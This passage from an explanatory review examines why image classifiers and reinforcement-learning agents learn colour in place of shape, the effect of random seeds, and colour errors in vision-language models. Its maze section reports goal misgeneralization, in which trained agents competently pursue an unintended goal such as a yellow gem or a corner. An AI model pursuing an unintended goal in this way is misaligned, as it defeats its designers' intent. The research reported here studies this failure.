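where a is the amplification and μ is the distance of a class's average from the dividing line, which grows with predictivity. A core feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28, and a shortcut that is right 85% of the time has μ = 1.04. An amplification only 1.24 times as large is then enough for the shortcut to outweigh the better feature.

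In pictures, size has much the same effect as amplification. Hermann and colleagues placed a circle and a square in each picture and made the colour of each one a clue to the label. ResNet-18, another convolutional network, relied too much on the larger object's colour, even when it was the less reliable clue. Both features were colours, so colour alone cannot explain the result, but the effect of size suggests why "any red" might be easy to learn from photographs of shirts. The red of a shirt covers a large part of the picture, while the details that distinguish a worn shirt from draped cloth, such as a collar or a cuff, take up few pixels.

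The researchers found the same effect in Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds on land or water backgrounds. When the background didn't match the bird, the network classified more birds correctly if the researchers had removed the background's colour or made the background smaller.

### What varies most in the raw pictures

Li and colleagues offer a related explanation, based on how much the pictures differ from each other. They tested it on *Colored MNIST*, a standard collection of handwritten digits with colour added, which researchers often use to study colour as a proxy. In their version, the task is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They coloured 90% of the low digits red and 90% of the high digits green, so a model can classify 90% of the pictures correctly by colour alone and all of them by shape.

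They calculated how much of the total variation between pictures comes from colour:

share of colour = Σ_c N_c ‖μ_c − μ‖² / Σ_i ‖X_i − μ‖²

Here X_i is a single picture, μ is the average of all the pictures, μ_c is the average picture of colour c, and N_c is the number of pictures of that colour. The share is 25.43% for colour and 16.61% for low and high digits.

The true gap is wider than these figures show, because the digit groups also differ in colour. Red makes up 90% of one group and 10% of the other, a difference of 0.8. That difference alone would give the digit groups a share of about 16.3% (0.8² × 25.43%). The shapes of the digits therefore account for very little of the 16.61%.

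Variation matters because, if many pixels differ in the same way between the classes, a small change to the parameters can reduce the loss on many pictures at once. Li and colleagues show mathematically that, under assumptions about the network and the data, a network early in training responds most strongly to the directions in which the data vary most. In their experiment, the network learned colour quickly, and the digit became the dominant feature only later.

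That later change probably depended on the exceptions. A network that has learned only colour still gets one picture in ten wrong, so the loss stays high enough to drive further learning. But if every red pixel in the red-shirt photographs belongs to a red shirt, a network that has learned to detect any red makes no such errors, so the loss drives almost no further learning about the shirt.

The training method also affects the bias towards colour. Adding random noise to the pictures increased it, and calculating each update from a small batch instead of all the pictures reduced it. The theory of Li and colleagues predicts that training on all the pictures at once ends with every picture reinforcing the colour rule, while small batches favour the digit. The measured difference was smaller than this suggests, with accuracy on ordinary test pictures of 97.10% for the full set and 98.06% for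 batches of 128. Colour alone would give about 90%, so both networks must have learned a good deal about the digits.

These explanations overlap, and the experiments don't fully separate them. Amplifying a feature makes it vary more, so availability and variation often go together. In Wolnitza and Dellen's pictures, both cues used 27 pixels, so their size cannot explain the difference in preference. But the dots were in different places in each class, while the symbols could be anywhere, so the class averages differed much more in the dots, which were also the simpler cue.

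### Photographs where colour matters less

Networks do not always rely most on colour. Scimeca and colleagues repeated their test on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by age, gender and ethnicity, and no single cue dominated. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The researchers connect the reliance on ethnicity with skin colour, although ethnicity labels also correlate with other facial features. None of the three cues fully explained the networks' accuracy on the diagonal pictures, so the networks had probably also used an unlabelled cue.

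To see how much colour matters for ordinary object recognition, Singh, Bay and Mirabile (2020), in *Assessing The Importance Of Colours For CNNs In Object Recognition*, trained convolutional networks on photographs in natural colours. They tested them on the same kinds of photographs in natural colours, in grey and with the colour channels swapped, which produces blue strawberries. They trained some networks from scratch and started others from a network already trained on ImageNet. These are the accuracies of ResNet-18 on two of the collections:

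| Photographs | Training | Natural colours | Grey | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10, 10 broad classes | From scratch | 70.3% | 64.1% | 52.5% |
| STL-10, 10 broad classes | Pre-trained | 88.1% | 80.6% | 73.5% |
| Oxford-Flowers, 102 kinds of flower | From scratch | 92.0% | 16.9% | 9.7% |
| Oxford-Flowers, 102 kinds of flower | Pre-trained | 97.4% | 64.8% | 56.3% |

Without colour, the network lost only about six points on STL-10, but on flowers a network trained from scratch was almost useless. Four architectures behaved similarly on the same collection, so the researchers concluded that dependence on colour comes more from the dataset than from the architecture. Overall, they still concluded that convolutional networks often rely heavily on colour.

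Some of that reliance is reasonable, because colour helps to identify a flower. Part of the loss may also come from the pictures being unfamiliar. By the researchers' measure, the swapped pictures differed more from the training pictures than the grey ones did. The effect of pre-training matters for the red-shirt detector, as a developer today would probably start from a pre-trained network. Such a network already has useful features for recognising objects, so it should learn "red figure" more easily than a network trained from scratch, and that would help with the apple but not with the lamp.

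Colour matters even less in street scenes. Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024), in *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, studied networks that label each pixel of a picture as road, car, person and so on. They trained a separate network on each cue or combination of cues and tested it on ordinary pictures. The score for each class is the area where the prediction and the true region overlap, divided by the area they cover together, and the final score is the average over all classes. On Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from 50 cities, convolutional networks scored as follows:

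| Information in the training pictures | Score |
|---|---|
| Colour of one pixel at a time | 11.3% |
| Texture and colour | 20.1% |
| Shape and colour | 42.2% |
| Everything except hue and saturation | 64.2% |
| Everything | 65.2% |

Removing hue and saturation lowered the score by one point. On a varied collection of indoor and outdoor photographs, it made almost no difference (45.4% compared with 45.5%).

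The comparison doesn't show which cue a network would rely on if it had them all, because Mütze and colleagues measured what a network can learn when it has only certain cues. The scores also partly reflect how much ordinary pictures differ from the altered ones used in training. A network trained on edge drawings scored 13.4% on ordinary photographs, but 55.8% when the researchers turned the test photographs into edge drawings too.

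The biggest difference between these studies and the red-shirt detector is in the labels. Cars and pedestrians come in all colours, so hue is little help in identifying them, but a detector can't identify red shirts without using colour. These studies are therefore good evidence that networks don't always rely on colour, but weaker evidence that a red-shirt detector would learn to recognise shirts.

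### Shape, texture and what a conflict test measures

A similar debate concerns shape and *texture*, an object's fine surface pattern, such as fur or wrinkled skin. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet more often named the object the texture came from, whereas people more often went by the shape.

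*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) argues that a test in which two cues disagree shows which one dominates, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. The result can also change with the training data and with how recognisable each cue is in the test pictures. A network that classifies by texture may still encode shape in its intermediate layers. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) instead weakens shape, texture or colour one at a time, measures the loss in accuracy, and reaches the conclusion in its title.

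This criticism matters for claims about how networks recognise objects in general, but less for the red-shirt errors. When a white shirt is under a red lamp, the cues conflict, so the dominant cue decides whether the detector makes the mistake. Information about the cloth in an intermediate layer doesn't prevent the mistake if the final answer follows the pixels, but it could help a developer retrain the detector. When Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a Colored MNIST network to name digits or colours, they found three units that carried the digit and one that carried the colour.

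### Is it rational to use the proxy?

The network has arguably done nothing wrong. In the training photographs, red pixels always mean a red shirt, and choosing the simplest rule that fits is normally good practice. Scimeca and colleagues point out that the same bias towards simple functions is a leading explanation of why large networks work on new data even though they have enough parameters to memorise their training examples.

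The objection is even stronger when the evidence about the cloth is imperfect. Suppose that red and other shirts are equally common, and that a detector's estimate of the cloth is right 90% of the time and the pixel colour 85% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent. If the cloth estimate indicates "not red" and the pixels indicate "red", the odds that the shirt is red are

(0.10 / 0.90) × (0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 0.63

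which is a probability of about 39%. The best answer is still "not red", but the pixels have made it less certain. If the cloth estimate were right only 80% of the time, the probability would be about 59%, and the best answer would follow the pixels. A detector that ignored the proxy would then make more mistakes.

This is why Hermann and colleagues define bias as a network's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's. Their trained networks still relied on the shortcut more than the data justified. In Waterbirds, they kept the bird a 99% reliable clue and gradually made the background more predictive. The network's accuracy on pictures with a contradictory background fell sharply, while the best classifier was much less affected. So the objection explains only part of the reliance on proxies.

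The calculation also holds only while pixel colour is as reliable as it was in training. Under a strong red lamp, pixel colour no longer separates red shirts from white ones, so the odds depend on the cloth estimate alone. In the first example, the probability of a red shirt drops from 39% to 10%. A detector that still gives the pixels their old weight will get this probability wrong. A developer may know that the robot will work under coloured lamps, but the training photographs don't show this, so a rule can be a reasonable inference from the photographs and still work poorly for the robot.

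Networks can learn to use the intended feature when some training examples contradict the proxy. Wolnitza and Dellen gave 23% of their pictures dots that indicated the wrong class, while the symbols remained correct. The network with 100 hidden units then classified the symbols alone with 85.01% accuracy, up from 33.26%. It still used the dots, and classified those alone with 77.38% accuracy. A single correctly labelled photograph of a white shirt under a red lamp would contradict "any red", "red region" and "red figure". But a large network can memorise a few exceptions and keep using the old rule elsewhere. Wolnitza and Dellen's training set contained more than 5,000 misleading pictures.

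## Would the same training produce the same mistake twice?

Suppose a developer finds that the red-shirt detector accepts white shirts under a red lamp, and trains a second detector on the same photographs with the same program. Training involves chance, and a number called the *random seed* determines such things as the starting parameters and the order in which the program uses the photographs. With a different seed, the second detector ends up with different parameters, though it may get the same test score.

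If the training data favoured one wrong rule strongly enough, both copies would learn it and make the same mistakes. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe *underspecified* training procedures, which can instead produce many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. Ordinary tests can't distinguish these models, so which one the developer gets depends on chance, but the models may behave differently on unfamiliar data.

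To measure this, they trained ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, all from one pre-trained version, so these differed only in the last stage of training. They then tested every copy on ordinary photographs and on strongly altered ones. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets:

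| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

A ResNet-50 two standard deviations above the average would have an accuracy of about 24.5% on pixelated photographs, compared with about 14.9% for a ResNet-50 two standard deviations below the average. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on the altered ones.

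Copies with equal accuracy also disagreed about individual pictures. On average, two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs. They disagreed on 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions, compared with 25% for the same kinds of object in ImageNet. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

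Two copies can even give the same answer using different features, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls *decision-basis multiplicity*. The difference appears only when an input separates the features, and a series of maze experiments shows how this can happen with colour.

### A yellow line, a yellow gem and a red line

The mazes come from research on *reinforcement learning*, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent still acts competently in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. They trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. An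 agent that got stuck or wandered aimlessly would have shown a loss of capability instead.

In another version, the agent earned its reward by reaching a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. The researchers then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. If the designers wanted it to find lines, this was goal misgeneralization, but the training reward would have been the same if they had wanted it to find yellow things.

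The result looks like the preference for colour over shape that Scimeca and colleagues found in image classifiers. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tested whether that preference explains the result. They first noticed a flaw in the original maze. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 mazes, this erased the red line from the agent's input about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time.

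They built a simpler maze of 5 × 5 squares without dead ends and drew new lines and gems that stayed visible after shrinking. Each colour channel of these objects was set to either 0 or 255, the lowest or highest possible value. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours. They trained over 1,000 agents and evaluated them on more than 10 million *episodes*, or runs through a maze.

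### Which colour channel the agent uses

Ramanauskas and Şimşek began with 100 agents trained to reach a yellow line against patterned backgrounds. The agents differed only in the random seed, which also determined the training mazes. Each agent then ran the same 1,000 new mazes, each with two objects. They measured capability by the number of steps an agent took to reach an object, which averaged about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random.

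The researchers measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other. An agent can step on the wrong object by accident on its way to the right one, so even a complete preference would not give 100%. To find the realistic maximum, they tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference for one object, 20% as a full preference for the other, and 50% as no preference.

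Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still went to the gem. An agent that simply put colour before shape should have chosen the gem both times.

The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose depends on how a picture stores yellow. A yellow pixel has high red and green values and no blue, so an agent can find a yellow line on a black background using only the red channel or only the green one. In the red channel, a red line looks exactly like the yellow line from training, and a green line is invisible. In the green channel, it is the other way round. The yellow gem appears in both channels, but with a new shape. An agent that used one channel and had learned something about the line's shape should therefore choose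 as follows:

| Choice | Using only red | Using only green |
|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Red line | Yellow gem |
| Green line or yellow gem | Yellow gem | Green line |
| Red line or green line | Red line | Green line |

The patterned backgrounds complicate this because their colours are unevenly distributed between the channels, which can make an object easier to detect in one channel than in another. The researchers suspected this was why the red and green lines gave such different results. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the two results became much more alike. When these agents had to choose between a red and a green line, about as many preferred red as green. Many had no strong preference, which suggests they used both channels.

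If the explanation is right, an agent that prefers the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. The researchers fitted a straight line to the two preferences across the agents and found that the first accounts for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). Measurement noise can explain little of the remaining 44%, because with 1,000 mazes per agent the standard error of each preference is at most about 1.6 percentage points.

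Some agents clearly didn't fit the pattern. One preferred the green line to the red line, but also preferred the red line to the yellow gem. If it had used only the green channel, it would not have detected the red line and would have gone to the gem. The researchers suggest that it may have learned both colour and shape, with shape mattering more.

A further experiment is harder to reconcile with the channel explanation. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the line. They expected no misgeneralization. In the red channel, a yellow line looks the same as the red training line, so the agents should have preferred it to a red gem, but they split about evenly. The researchers could not explain this. Training may have left the agents' response to green to chance, because the goal never contained any green.

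Langosco and colleagues described their results as consistent across seeds, and most of the first 100 agents in the simpler maze made the same choice between the red line and the yellow gem. The green line revealed the differences between them. Agreement on one conflict case is therefore weak evidence that two copies have learned the same rule.

### Rare behaviour among 512 agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. White has high values in all three channels, so there are more ways to detect it. They tested each agent with 11 pairs of objects and searched the results for unusual behaviour.

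Only one of the 512 agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Two others showed no preference between the white line they had trained on and a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Another did worse than random movement when each line appeared in only one channel. One had no colour preference in any test and was highly capable in all of them.

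A search through so many results will inevitably find some oddities. One agent slightly preferred cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, but its preferences were all between 45% and 50%, and the researchers attributed this to chance. A strong preference over 1,000 mazes is not that kind of measurement error. It is much less certain how often agents with such a strong preference occur, since one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. If the rate is one in 512, a developer who trains ten copies has about a 2% chance of getting such an agent.

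### A detector for red shirts that ignores the red channel

The same ambiguity can arise in a red-shirt detector. Suppose all the training photographs show either red or white shirts under a white lamp. A high red value can't separate them, because white cloth reflects red light too. A low green value can, and so can a low blue value. One trained copy might therefore answer yes when the shirt's green value is below 0.45, and another when its blue value is below 0.45. With the lamps and shirts from the earlier example, and a yellow shirt that reflects (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), they answer as follows:

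| Shirt and lamp | Pixel value | Low green | Low blue | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red shirt, white lamp | (0.81, 0.09, 0.09) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| White shirt, white lamp | (0.81, 0.81, 0.81) | No | No | No |
| White shirt, red lamp | (0.81, 0.09, 0.09) | Yes | Yes | No |
| White shirt, blue lamp | (0.09, 0.09, 0.81) | Yes | No | No |
| Red shirt, blue lamp | (0.09, 0.01, 0.09) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
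| Yellow shirt, white lamp | (0.81, 0.81, 0.09) | No | Yes | No |

Neither copy has anything like a concept of red or uses the red channel. Both score perfectly on the ordinary test and make the same mistake under the red lamp. But only the first mistakes a white shirt under a blue lamp for a red one, and only the second accepts a yellow shirt as red. Both correctly identify the red shirt under the blue lamp, but only because it is dark in the green and blue channels. A developer who found the blue-lamp error in the first copy and retrained might get the second, and wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

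A real collection would probably include photographs of blue and yellow shirts, which would eliminate these two rules. Its labels still wouldn't determine how to classify some combinations of colour and light.

### Larger networks and real robots

The maze experiments used pure colours, a tiny environment and fairly small networks. One of the cheese-seeking networks that Langosco and colleagues trained had 3.5 million parameters, according to *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that real pictures rarely contain such pure colours. They also think their maze may be too simple for agents to learn general ideas of colour or shape, and expect that more complex agents could have a real preference between the two.

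Seeds can matter for larger models that control physical robots. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained several robot policies, including SmolVLA, which is built on a pre-trained vision-language model, to put a green ball in a basket by imitating a human operator. Four copies of SmolVLA trained on the same 200 demonstrations, differing only in the seed, started moving the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten trials. In a follow-up study, *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026), Cowling reports that these copies differed by only about 1% in how closely their predicted movements matched demonstrations kept out of training. That test couldn't reveal this failure to start, because the operator always moved in the demonstrations.

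The demonstrations typically began with almost three seconds of stillness, and Cowling suggests that the seed mainly affected how strongly each copy learned to reproduce that pause. Two other policies, ACT and π0.5, showed no clear differences between seeds, but ten trials per copy could reveal only large effects. Retesting the same trained model changed its score by an average of two successes in ten. The study also used only one arm and one task.

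Other robot policies varied little. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) trained policies with four different image encoders, using three seeds for each. Average success over twelve tasks had a standard deviation between seeds of 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points, and the encoders always ranked in the same order. *TAVIS* (2026) trained the π0 policy three times and found that the timing of its anticipatory gaze was stable. But an average over tasks can hide disagreements about particular cases, and the *TAVIS* comparison used conditions like those in training, where copies of an underspecified model would be expected to agree.

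The seed can also affect ordinary test scores. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted a vision-language model to detect objects in several image collections, with three seeds for each. The standard deviation of the detection score averaged 28% of its mean, so a developer who trained more than one copy would see the difference on the usual test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a mathematical proof could guarantee that small changes to an input would not alter the model's answer. The standard deviation across ten seeds was 28.8 percentage points, whereas an earlier study of ResNet-50 found 0.1 percentage points for ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

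Ramanauskas and Şimşek asked whether the largest AI models might also include rare outliers. *PolyPythias* (2025) offers some evidence from 50 training runs of language models in five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent overall, but a few runs were outliers. None of these studies of larger models tested whether copies rely on different colour cues. That test would require training the same model many times, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider infeasible for the largest models.

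## Do current vision models still make these confusions?

The networks that learned colour instead of shape were mostly small, and researchers had built their training data to contain the confound. A developer who needs a red-shirt detector today would more likely start from a large model trained on captioned photographs from the web, which show shirts in many more kinds of light and setting. This broader data could make the old mistakes rare, or the model could still make them in situations that few web photographs show.

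### Errors from the camera and the lamp

An early large test concerned errors in white balance. People usually throw away pictures with a strong colour cast, so web collections consist mostly of correctly balanced pictures, and networks trained on them see few badly balanced ones. In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) made ten new versions of each of 49,101 ImageNet test photographs by combining five white-balance settings with two styles of later colour processing. They derived the colour changes from 1,797 other photographs, each of which they had in a correct version and in all ten combinations.

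Six networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs lost 10.2 to 11.2 percentage points of accuracy on the new versions. AlexNet, from 2012, and the much deeper ResNet-101 lost about the same. For most photographs, one of the five settings was close to correct, so the loss on the clearly miscoloured versions was probably larger than the average. Two networks that label each pixel of a scene lost only 2 to 3 points, which fits the earlier finding that hue matters little for labelling street scenes.

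The colour temperature settings ranged from 2,850 to 7,500 kelvin, roughly from a household bulb to an overcast sky. A red lamp that emits almost no green or blue light changes a picture far more than a shift across that range.

Early vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words, were sensitive to light too. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) describes an attack that alters the lighting in photographs to make such models fail. It lowered five models' scores on questions about the photographs by 10.5 to 16.3 points. LLaVA-1.5 dropped from 78.6 to 63.7, while a variant of the attack labelled "random" lowered it to 69.0. An attack is meant to find especially harmful lighting, so the smaller drop is probably the better guide to how the model would perform in an ordinary room.

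### Colour constancy in vision-language models

Those scores show that light disturbs the answers, but not whether a model can tell a change in the light from a change in the surface. *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested that more directly in 155 models. Its benchmark, ConstancyBench, adapts psychology tasks on colour, size and shape. The paper reports 236 experiments in some places and 253 in others. Its counts of photographs and videos, classic test images and computer-generated images add up to 253.

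The models averaged 58.8% on colour, 58.4% on size and 72.3% on shape. Scores on the whole benchmark ranged from below 20% for some small models to above 90% for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Larger models did better on colour, but not by much. The researchers fitted this line, where N is the number of parameters in billions:

colour accuracy = 0.489 + 0.099 × log₁₀ N

A model with one billion parameters should therefore score about 49%, and each tenfold increase in size should add about 10 points. If that trend held, a model would need about 14 trillion parameters to reach 90%. Size accounts for only about 10% of the variation in colour scores (R² = 0.097), so differences in training data and method probably matter more. Sun and colleagues nonetheless describe the trend as a scaling law for perceptual stability.

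A newer benchmark shows an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, doing slightly better than people when the light changes. Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026), in *APPCON-BENCH*, rendered single objects on a wooden surface, combining 135 materials, ten shapes and six lighting environments. In the simplest task, the participant sees a reference object and two candidates, and picks the candidate made of the same material. The candidates share one shape and one lighting environment, and either the shape or the lighting differs from the reference. The researchers compared 12 open-weight models with 420 people, 84 for each of five tasks. The best model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored as follows:

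| What differs from the reference | People | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| Shape | 83.1% | 74.1% |
| Both kinds of trial together | 80.2% | 77.0% |

The pattern was the same with a third candidate, although all scores were lower. The model may have matched small details of the surface pattern, which survive a change of lighting but stretch and bend on a different shape. If so, it would not need to infer anything about the lamp.

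The benchmark tests how glossy and how metallic a surface is, not its colour, so the result doesn't show that Qwen3.8-27B would recognise a white shirt under a red lamp. It also doesn't show how closed models perform. In another task, which is closer to the robot's order to find *all* the people in red shirts, participants had to pick every match from six candidates. At most two were correct, and the models systematically picked too many.

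### Photographs with the colours changed

The wrong colours can also stop a detector from recognising the person or the shirt. Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ColorBench*, tested this by recolouring photographs and asking questions that do not depend on colour. They shifted the hue of the whole picture, of the object in question or of the largest unrelated area by 90, 180 or 270 degrees around the colour wheel. Each of 493 photographs therefore had nine recoloured versions, and a model got credit only if it answered correctly on the original and all nine.

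InternVL2.5-78B, an open-weight model, scored highest of the 32 models, at 86.2%. GPT-4o scored only 46.2%, lower than several models with seven or eight billion parameters, but its score rose to 69.9% when the researchers had it reason step by step before answering.

The strict scoring makes these failures look more frequent than they are. If errors on the ten versions were independent, a score of 46.2% would mean about 93% accuracy on each version, and 86.2% would mean about 98.5%. The score also mixes two abilities, because a model that can't answer the question about the original photograph gets no credit either.

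Other parts of the benchmark ask about colour itself:

| Task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with reasoning | Gemini 2 Flash with reasoning | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object's colour, or say if a colour is present | 76.3% | 77.6% | 82.9% | 92.0% |
| Identify the object with a given colour | 80.5% | 83.1% | 88.3% | 90.1% |
| Count the objects with a given colour | 29.1% | 33.0% | 38.8% | 81.3% |
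| Compare colours in an optical illusion | 50.5% | 44.1% | 40.9% | 63.0% |

Of these tasks, identifying an object by its colour is the closest to finding a red shirt, and the best models were almost as good at it as people. The illusions are closer to the lamp problem, because the surroundings make the colours misleading. Reasoning made both models worse at the illusions. Liang and colleagues examined the answers and suggest that with more steps, the models focused on the misleading surroundings instead of comparing the two colours. Most models did better on the illusions when the pictures were in greyscale.

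Vision-language models can misname colours even without differences in lighting or surroundings. Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025), in *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, tested six models on plain patches of colour. On 111 strong, typical colours, the models agreed with human naming 83% to 100% of the time. On a full set of 330, which includes pale and in-between shades, they agreed with two computational models of human naming 64% to 83% of the time. A detector built on such a model can therefore put the boundary between red and pink in a different place than people would, even in daylight.

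A model's boundary between colour names can also change from one answer to the next. Each model named each of 957 colour patches 100 times. GLM4.1V had 24 colour names that it gave to at least one patch all 100 times, while Qwen2.5 had only two. Part of that difference arises because Qwen2.5 used many more names, so it had more ways to vary its answer.

### The colour an object usually has

Models trained on captions learn that bananas are yellow and fire engines are red, and they can answer from that knowledge instead of from the picture. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) tests this with grey pictures of objects. When asked for the colour of the object in the image, Molmo answered "gray" in 23.4% of cases, PaliGemma in 17.3% and mPLUG-Owl in 14.9%. The paper suggests that the models may be relying on knowledge of typical colours or favouring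 certain answers. When asked for the object's typical colour, PaliGemma was right in only 4.1% of cases, so knowledge of typical colours can't be the whole explanation.

"Yellow" is also a sensible answer to a question about the colour of a banana in a black-and-white photograph. People judge the colours of familiar objects well under coloured light partly because they know what colour those objects should be. That knowledge leads to the wrong answer if someone has painted the banana grey. It should affect judgements about shirts less than those about bananas, because shirts have no usual colour unless they are part of a uniform.

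Lin, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, built a larger test of this kind from generated pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a black banana or a cat larger than a house. A language model wrote the descriptions and questions, an image generator drew the pictures, and five people checked the results. Each picture has six multiple-choice questions, on such things as the kind, colour and number of the objects. The researchers also made a set of ordinary pictures in the same way. These are the scores of six of the eight models:

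| Model | Ordinary pictures | Odd pictures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL 7B | 81.0% | 35.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 79.2% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.7% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 52.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 92.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 86.1% | 60.0% |

People scored 96.0% on the odd pictures. On those with an odd attribute, such as a strange colour, GPT-4.1 scored 58.9%.

The scoring again exaggerates the gap, because a model gets credit for a picture only if it answers all six questions correctly. If errors were independent, GPT-4.1's scores would correspond to about 97.5% accuracy per question on ordinary pictures and about 92% on odd ones.

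The ordinary set was also easier because it has a common-sense question in place of the odd set's question about what is strange in the picture. When the researchers replaced the pictures with random noise, the models still answered the common-sense question correctly more than 95% of the time on average. They evidently didn't need the picture, so that part of the ordinary score doesn't measure how well they use one.

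### Snow, streets and black shirts

The best-known old example of a background confound is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin trained it in 2016 on photographs in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not. They chose such photographs to test whether people would notice the fault when shown which parts of a picture the classifier relied on. The example shows that narrow data can produce such a classifier, but not how often developers produce one by accident.

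Backgrounds also affect models trained on broad data. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, asked vision-language models whether a photograph contained a given object. Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in streets, but only 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also wrongly reported a hydrant seven times as often in pictures of streets as in random pictures.

To find such cues without human labelling, the researchers had GPT-4 suggest up to 32 things that often appear with each object. An object detector ranked the photographs by how clearly each thing was present. The model under test then answered yes-or-no questions about the highest- and lowest-ranked photographs, and the *spurious gap* is the difference in its rate of "yes":

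gap = P(yes | object and cue present) − P(yes | object present, cue absent)

For GPT-4o-mini on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the rates were 88.0% and 67.6%, a gap of 20.4 points. In photographs without the object, false alarms were 26 times as frequent when the cue was present. That ratio doesn't show how common false alarms were, because the rate without the cue may have been very low.

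For each object, the researchers kept the cue with the largest gap, so these figures show the worst case. A random baseline in the paper suggests that the gaps are not just noise. But photographs without the usual surroundings may also show the object smaller or partly hidden, or differ in other ways that make it harder to recognise. False alarms are harder to explain this way, since an object that isn't there can't be too small to recognise. Models also often reported an object after the researchers had removed the parts of the input that represented it.

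All five models in the study showed significant gaps, including Qwen-3.5-9B from 2026. Naming the misleading cues in the question made little difference. The image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers for the language model, had similar biases on its own, so the language model is not the only source of the problem.

Models can use clothing as a cue for the word "person". *SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied models that score how well a picture matches a piece of text, which search systems use to rank pictures. When one version of CLIP, a widely used model of this type, ranked a collection of face photographs by how well they matched "person", black shirts were 5.9 percentage points less common at the top of the ranking than in the whole collection. In a second collection, the shift was 1.9 points in the same direction. Across all the models, 14 of the 15 shifts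 that could be compared went in the same direction in both collections.

An automatic captioning program supplied the descriptions of the pictures, and it makes mistakes of its own. Parent and colleagues show that this need not reverse the result. If the program mentions a black shirt in a share α of the pictures that contain one and in a share β of those that don't, then on average

measured shift = (α − β) × true shift

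With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, a true shift of −10 points would appear as −7. The measured shift has the right sign as long as α is greater than β. The formula assumes that the program is equally accurate for the top pictures and the rest, which might not be true if, for example, the top pictures are also the best lit.

Every photograph in that collection shows a person, so a low rank for a black shirt is not an error in itself. It becomes one when a system keeps only the best hundred matches, or only those above a fixed score, and leaves out people because of their clothes. In the red-shirt detector, whether something counts as a "person" would then depend on the shirt, although the designers meant the two to be separate.

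### Clothing colour in surveillance pictures

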